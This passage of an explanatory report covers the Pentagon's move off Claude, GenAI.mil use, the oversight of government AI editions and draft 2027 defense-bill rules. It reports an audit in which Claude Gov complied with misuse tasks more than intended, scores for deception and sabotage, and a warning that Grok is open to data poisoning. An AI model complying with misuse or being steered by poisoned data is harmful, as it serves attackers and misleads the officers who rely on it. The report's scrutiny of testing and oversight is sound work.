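There are no official findings on this strike, but outsiders have commented on it. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that AI had helped with the targeting but that he believed a human had made the final decision. He has experience in such matters, but his belief is not evidence of what happened.

### Replacing Claude on classified networks

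On February 27, Hegseth gave Anthropic six months to hand over its services to another provider, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026). Officials expected the handover to be difficult. One had conceded to Axios that "the other model companies are just behind" in specialized government applications. A source told Axios that Claude appeared to lead in several areas of military interest, including offensive cyber operations.

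Replacing Claude was difficult partly because contractors had built it into many separate programs, and someone had to remove it from each one. Any replacement also had to pass the usual security reviews. An expert named Kahn told Scientific American that software changes at the Pentagon can be "excruciating", and that even installing Microsoft Office takes months. Each model also makes its own kinds of mistakes, so people who had learned to expect Claude's over months of use had to adjust.

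The early announcements show that policy could change well before practice did. On March 17, Stanley said that it would take more than a month even to start moving the Iran operations to another model. Three days later, a Marine Corps colonel, citing recent guidance from the department, said that the Marines would not be using Claude in Maven, as Rozouvan and Barton reported in *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*.

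The Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors to find and remove every Anthropic product by September 1, earlier than the Pentagon's own deadline. Breaking Defense first reported the order, and the Taiwanese outlet TechNews described it in *封殺速度加快，美空軍內部下令全面移除 Anthropic 期限比五角大廈還早* (2026).

Michael told Vincent and other reporters that the Pentagon had moved about 90% of the work by September 10. He said that all of the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago" and that the rest was on track to move by the end of September. He did not say whether the 90% referred to programs, users or the volume of work. If it referred to programs, the remaining 10% could include the hardest ones to change.

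By that date, more than six months had passed since Hegseth's announcement, so the move had overrun his original schedule. Michael's forecast doesn't show that the Pentagon finished by the end of September. The appeals court ruling of September 25 left Anthropic's exclusion in place, according to Reuters, and so removed one possible reason to stop the move.

Michael praised the replacements, saying that Maven users who had seen newer versions of ChatGPT "liked it a lot better than Anthropic" and that they found Grok "way faster than both of them". This is weak evidence about the quality of the models. Michael cited no tests, and he had led the negotiations with Anthropic, which gave him a strong incentive to present its removal as a success. Users may well have been comparing a new ChatGPT with an old Claude, because the Pentagon was unlikely to install new versions of Claude after excluding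 Anthropic.

His remarks indicate that OpenAI's and xAI's models now handle work in Maven that Claude used to do. Little is publicly known about how the military uses them there. If OpenAI runs its own safeguards in Maven, as it says it does for its classified service, it might be able to answer a question like the one Bloomberg asked Amodei. But Maven is Palantir's software, and Michael did not describe how ChatGPT runs inside it.

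### Everyday use of GenAI.mil

Hegseth told Pentagon staff to start using GenAI.mil for their unclassified work and wanted them to use AI "every single day", Fortune (2026) reported. The Pentagon has since said that the portal cut "many tasks from months to days", according to DW, which does not identify the tasks or explain how the Pentagon measured the savings.

The average user appears to be far from following Hegseth's order, judging by the Pentagon's own figures. In an announcement that Warren quoted, the Pentagon reported that 1.3 million people had written "tens of millions" of prompts in five months. If the total was between 20 and 90 million, the average was about one to three prompts per user per week, though regular users must have written more.

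Two officials who spoke anonymously to Vincent in September had very different experiences. One used the portal for "anything I can" and refused to look at the team's work unless someone had run it through AI at least once. The official accepted that the tools were imperfect but wanted to force staff to learn to use them.

The other official warned against overselling the Pentagon's progress. This official pays for Claude personally and estimated that 20 minutes with it at home produced as much work as four hours on government systems. The official attributed the difference to how the Pentagon provides its models. GenAI.mil did not connect to the official's email, offered no API and, the official said, could not be used to build agents.

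The complaint about agents seems to conflict with the Pentagon's claim that staff had deployed "hundreds of thousands of agents" by May. The Pentagon may be counting simple assistants that staff set up inside the portal, while the official wanted programs that could work across email and other software. Some offices may also have had features that others lacked.

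## Who tests and oversees the government versions

A developer that can't see how the military uses its model has to rely on others to notice mistakes and misuse. The table lists the main checks on a government edition.

| Check | What it can examine | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | The model before delivery, including its weights | Little or no view of classified use, unless it runs the service |
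| The Pentagon's testers | The delivered model on realistic, classified tasks | They belong to the organization that wants to use the model |
| CAISI, the government's AI testing body | Models and safeguards that developers agree to provide | Depends on the developers' cooperation |
| Inspectors general | Agency records, including classified ones | The defense secretary can stop some inquiries |
| Congress | Documents and briefings from the Pentagon, some of them classified | A single member can't force the Pentagon to answer |
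| Courts | Evidence about the dispute before them | Someone entitled to sue must bring a case |
| The press | Released documents and what sources reveal | Usually can't check classified claims |

### Anthropic's tests of Claude Gov

The most detailed public test results for a government edition come from its developer. In June 2025, Anthropic said in *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* that these models had gone through the same safety testing as every other Claude model. Alignment tests check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Anthropic published no results from such tests on Claude Gov until its February 2026 *Risk Report*, which has about a page on the main version then in use.

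That version was Claude Sonnet 4.5, a commercial model, with light further training to reduce refusals in classified settings. Anthropic tested it with an automated audit, in which another AI model tries to draw out bad behavior in simulated situations. Claude Gov complied significantly more than the comparison models with tasks that would ordinarily count as misuse. In some cases it complied where Anthropic had not meant to reduce refusals, possibly because the training also affected its behavior on other subjects. Scores for deception and sabotage hardly changed.

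This is the best public evidence on whether a developer can relax a model's refusals in one area only, and it suggests that Anthropic did not fully succeed. But the company gave no refusal rates, did not name the tasks and blacked out part of the passage to protect its intellectual property, so the additional cooperation could have involved fairly harmless questions or very dangerous ones. Anthropic set the finding aside because that part of its report covers sabotage by AI models, not misuse by people, but misuse seems at least as important for a model sold to armies and spy agencies.

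The published assessment was also narrower than the promise of equal testing suggests. Anthropic called it "lightweight", limited it to behavior in the automated audit, and used a simpler setup than usual because of "infrastructure limitations". The company justified this by saying that it had already assessed Sonnet 4.5 in a system card (the document a developer publishes about its tests of a new model) and that light training was unlikely to change the model's abilities or give it hidden goals. This argument is reasonable for abilities and goals, but less so for refusals, which the training was designed to change. Anthropic may have run further tests that it did not publish.

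No developer appears to have published a system card for a government edition. Outsiders who know which commercial model an edition is based on can read that model's card and guess how much the edition differs.

Anthropic's conclusion that the risk of sabotage is very low also depends on a stated assumption that no major government relies on Claude so heavily that the model could strongly influence high-stakes decisions. The company would reconsider if it received credible evidence to the contrary, but it has no direct way to look for such evidence on a classified network.

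### The Pentagon's own tests

The Pentagon can test a model on real classified tasks, which most of a developer's staff are not allowed to see. It tests each new version of Claude before approving it, according to the evidence in the California case, but it has published no results.

The Defense Department was also reluctant to discuss testing when it made its 2025 awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead* describes an attempt to find out whether and how officials had vetted the models beforehand. A defense official replied that the department would assess "both the opportunities and risks" during the prototype work and was following "risk management practices", but declined to elaborate. The reply covered current and future work, not whether anyone had tested the models before the awards.

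Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, called the reply a missed opportunity. He thought the official should simply have promised to work with the companies on testing. In his view, confidence in a model should come from both the developer's results and tests the government can run itself.

Shanahan also wanted to know whether the companies had given the government their models' weights, because the government could "do a lot more" with them than with access to the model alone. For example, testers with the weights could examine a model's internal activity, which they can't do by sending it prompts. An Anthropic official told DefenseScoop, "we do not share our model weights", but later court evidence that Anthropic supplies a copy for classified use seems to contradict this. Both could be true if a cloud company holds the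 copy and the Pentagon's testers can only send prompts to the model, as in the tests described in court.

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute argued that proper testing takes much longer than the Pentagon had spent on the four awards. She accepted that some experimental and research contracts may not need such testing, but the Pentagon had announced these awards as a way to address critical national security challenges. She also warned that even experiments carry risks. For example, if a company trains a model further on military data, an outsider may be able to extract some of that data from the model's answers.

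The Pentagon has reduced its capacity for independent testing. Its Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation checks whether military systems work under realistic conditions. According to Khlaaf, the Pentagon had halved the office's size by the time of the 2025 awards. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) noted that the Pentagon proposed in 2026 to cut the office's budget by two-thirds. These cuts leave fewer people who could test language models without reporting to the officials who are buying them. But the office mainly deals with large weapons programs, so the cuts do not prove that the Pentagon canceled any test of a language model.

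Congress has ordered the Pentagon to develop a standard way of assessing AI models. Section 1533 of the defense policy act for fiscal year 2026 gives a team of officials until June 2027 to write the framework (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, *The NDAA*, 2026). The Pentagon then has until January 2028 to assess its major AI systems, by which time GenAI.mil will have been open for two years. The law sets no minimum standard for models.

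The definition of a "major" system could also exclude some sensitive uses. It covers systems with at least 500 Pentagon users a year and leaves out those used only for research or testing. GenAI.mil easily qualifies, but a targeting tool used by 200 officers might not. Basumallik and colleagues warn that some of the most powerful systems may be available to only a few people.

### CAISI and the inspectors general

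The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests commercial AI models for the government. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how the company gave CAISI and its British counterpart prototypes of new safeguards before release, along with versions of its models ranging from unprotected to fully safeguarded. By comparing these versions, testers can distinguish a model's own behavior from the effect of the filters around it.

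The same method would suit a government edition, whose refusals and filters may differ from the public product's. There is no public sign that CAISI has tested one, but some government AI safety work is secret, so someone may have tested one without publishing the results. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported in August that the administration was developing secret safety measures with AI companies, while lawmakers criticized its AI strategy as "ad-hoc".

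Inspectors general are watchdogs inside government agencies. The Pentagon's inspector general can examine classified records and interview staff, so it could in principle compare a contract's limits with the logs of what users asked a model to do. The defense secretary may stop an inquiry that involves sensitive operations or intelligence, but Congress must then be told. No inspector general is known to have published a report on a government edition.

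### The warnings about Grok

Most of what is known about the government's reviews of Grok comes from a Wall Street Journal article of February 27, 2026, which Warren (2026) cited in a March 15 letter to Hegseth. The article reported that a classified NSA review had found security concerns with Grok that did not apply to other models, and that the GSA had raised concerns too.

People who had reviewed Grok for government use told the Journal that it was more vulnerable than other models to data poisoning, in which false or manipulated information corrupts the data a model depends on. For example, a hostile government could post thousands of false reports of troop movements in the hope that the model would later repeat them. This weakness would be especially serious if the Pentagon's Grok drew on live posts from X, as xAI once promised.

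The Pentagon's chief of responsible AI circulated memos warning about Grok's safety. The Journal reported that he later stepped down, partly because he felt safety had become "an afterthought" in the rush to adopt AI.

The reviewers seem to have done their job, but their warnings did not keep Grok off classified systems. Four days before the Journal's article, Axios had reported the agreement to use it there. It is not publicly known how serious the NSA considered the problems, or whether xAI fixed them before the military began using the model. The Pentagon may have decided it could manage the risk by restricting Grok's data or users.

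Warren asked Hegseth for a copy of the xAI agreement, a summary of the NSA's and GSA's concerns, and an explanation of how the Pentagon had dealt with each one. She also asked whether the Pentagon had put Grok through the usual testing and evaluation for military purchases, and how it would prevent Grok from contributing to targeting errors. Her deadline was March 30.

No reply to the Grok letter has become public. On July 6, Warren wrote again, complaining that the Pentagon had "provided no details" of its AI contracts beyond the permission for lawful operational use, despite earlier requests. She was referring to a separate letter she sent on March 23, so her complaint doesn't establish that the Grok letter went unanswered, and the Pentagon could have sent a classified reply. She requested the full contracts with all eight companies cleared for classified work and asked what tests the Pentagon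 uses to compare different models' accuracy on a given task.

Grok was apparently in use in Maven by September, which made Warren's question about targeting errors a practical one. An individual senator can publicize such questions, but only a committee or a full chamber can legally compel the Pentagon to answer.

### The contract records released in September 2026

The Intercept's lawsuit under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) produced more information about the 2025 contracts than Warren's letters did. The Intercept obtained more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted, with help from the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology.

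All four companies agreed to provide "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", in which they predict dangers their future models might create. They also promised briefings on how well their models perform, and exercises in which their engineers and policy experts work through simulated situations with Pentagon staff. The contracts say this should help the Pentagon "avoid strategic surprise".

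Such briefings could be valuable because a developer usually knows about a new model's abilities months before its customers do. But forecasts about the next model cannot replace test results for the one the military already has. The reported passages do not require a company to tell the Pentagon when its model fails a safety test, or to look for breaches of the usage terms. Khlaaf told The Intercept that the companies' risk forecasts so far had offered little evidence and tended to stress speculative dangers that suited their interests.

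The "System Oversight" section in OpenAI's February amendment is fully redacted. It could give the company's staff the right to review suspicious requests, or it could only specify who manages user accounts. The released xAI and Google papers have no such section, but outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI negotiated more oversight than those companies until the government produces their classified agreements.

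FOIA is a slow and uncertain check. The government initially decides what to redact, and in this case its lawyer confirmed and then disowned the document that mentioned "minimal refusal rates". Even a complete contract would show only what the parties are allowed to monitor, and someone would have to examine the logs to learn what users did.

The courts have a similar limitation. The judges in Anthropic's lawsuits were reviewing how the government had treated a supplier, and had no reason to examine whether the military had used Claude properly.

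### How much needs to be secret

The Pentagon has good reasons to keep some test results secret. A list of the prompts that mislead Grok would help an enemy attack it, and a description of what a classifier misses would help a user get around it. Realistic test questions may also reveal which missions the military is preparing for. If the questions became public, developers might train new models on them, deliberately or by accident, which would make later scores less reliable. Companies also want to protect their methods from competitors. The Intercept reported that the government cited military secrecy and corporate confidentiality when it redacted descriptions of the work it was buying.

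These reasons apply mainly to technical details. Shanahan told DefenseScoop that when he ran the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, he spoke publicly about testing without revealing anything sensitive, because "I owe it to people to talk about this". Vivian Dong of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology argues that the public deserves to know "how and under what constraints" the Pentagon uses the technology.

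On its Claude Gov page, Anthropic disclosed an unflattering result about a model used in classified work and withheld the parts it considered sensitive. The Pentagon could probably follow this precedent by announcing which office tested a model, whether that office had the power to block it, and whether the developer had corrected the serious faults. These disclosures would not help an attacker much.

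Redacting the entire "System Oversight" section is harder to justify than redacting test questions. Parts of it may describe the network's security, but a clause on whether OpenAI can report a suspected breach, and to whom, would reveal little about military operations. It would also help the public judge OpenAI's claim that it can verify compliance with its red lines.

### Human judgment and the 2027 defense bill

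The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Basumallik and colleagues cite a Congressional Research Service analyst who explains that a person may assess the situation and deploy a weapon that then operates by itself. Senior officials must normally approve such a weapon before formal development and again before use. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review if there is an urgent military need.

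The directive applies to weapon systems. A language model that ranks targets for an officer is not itself a weapon, so most uses of government editions probably never go through this review. For weapons that do, the Pentagon must report to Congress every year on the autonomous weapons it approves and, under the 2026 defense act, notify the defense committees within 30 days of granting a waiver.

The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, a subcommittee draft from May 2026, could extend these rules by requiring an updated policy that also covers AI systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force. This wording appears to include software such as Maven, even when an officer makes the final decision. The draft would also create a program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, and it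 calls for a framework to bring new models into use quickly.

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished a more detailed version on June 10. According to the Arms Control Association, the bill would require that operators be able to supervise and stop the covered systems, and that the systems record the data and logic behind each choice of target. The Pentagon would have to track failures, unintended behavior and near misses. The bill would also bar AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

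The requirement to keep targeting records would improve oversight the most, because after a strike such as the one on the school in Minab, investigators could check what the system had recommended and on what basis. But the committee assigned testing of these systems to the office whose budget the Pentagon wants to cut by two-thirds. None of the reported provisions would give developers access to records of how the military uses their models.

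The Senate text draws on several earlier proposals, mostly from Democrats, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes a provision from Senator Mark Kelly to keep people in charge of lethal force. The committee's protections against domestic surveillance are less specific than those in other Democratic bills. *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (Wilbanks and Chappell, 2026) argues that the Senate proposals still leave important gaps in the protection of civilians. Axios reported that Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to verify AI systems before the Pentagon awards a contract.

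The bill has moved slowly for reasons that have little to do with AI. It stalled in the Senate in July, as CBS News reported in *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections*. By mid-October, the full House had passed its version, but the Senate text was still the committee's, according to Cooper and Burke (2026) in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*. A week later, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, the Center for American Progress was still urging lawmakers to include strong limits in the final bill.

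Lawmakers had not settled the bill's contents by November 12, when Democrats were trying to remove a measure on weapons technology cooperation with Israel (Ioanes, 2026, *Democrats push to remove US-Israel tech measure from defense bill*). The AI provisions could still change or be dropped before the House and Senate agree on a final text.
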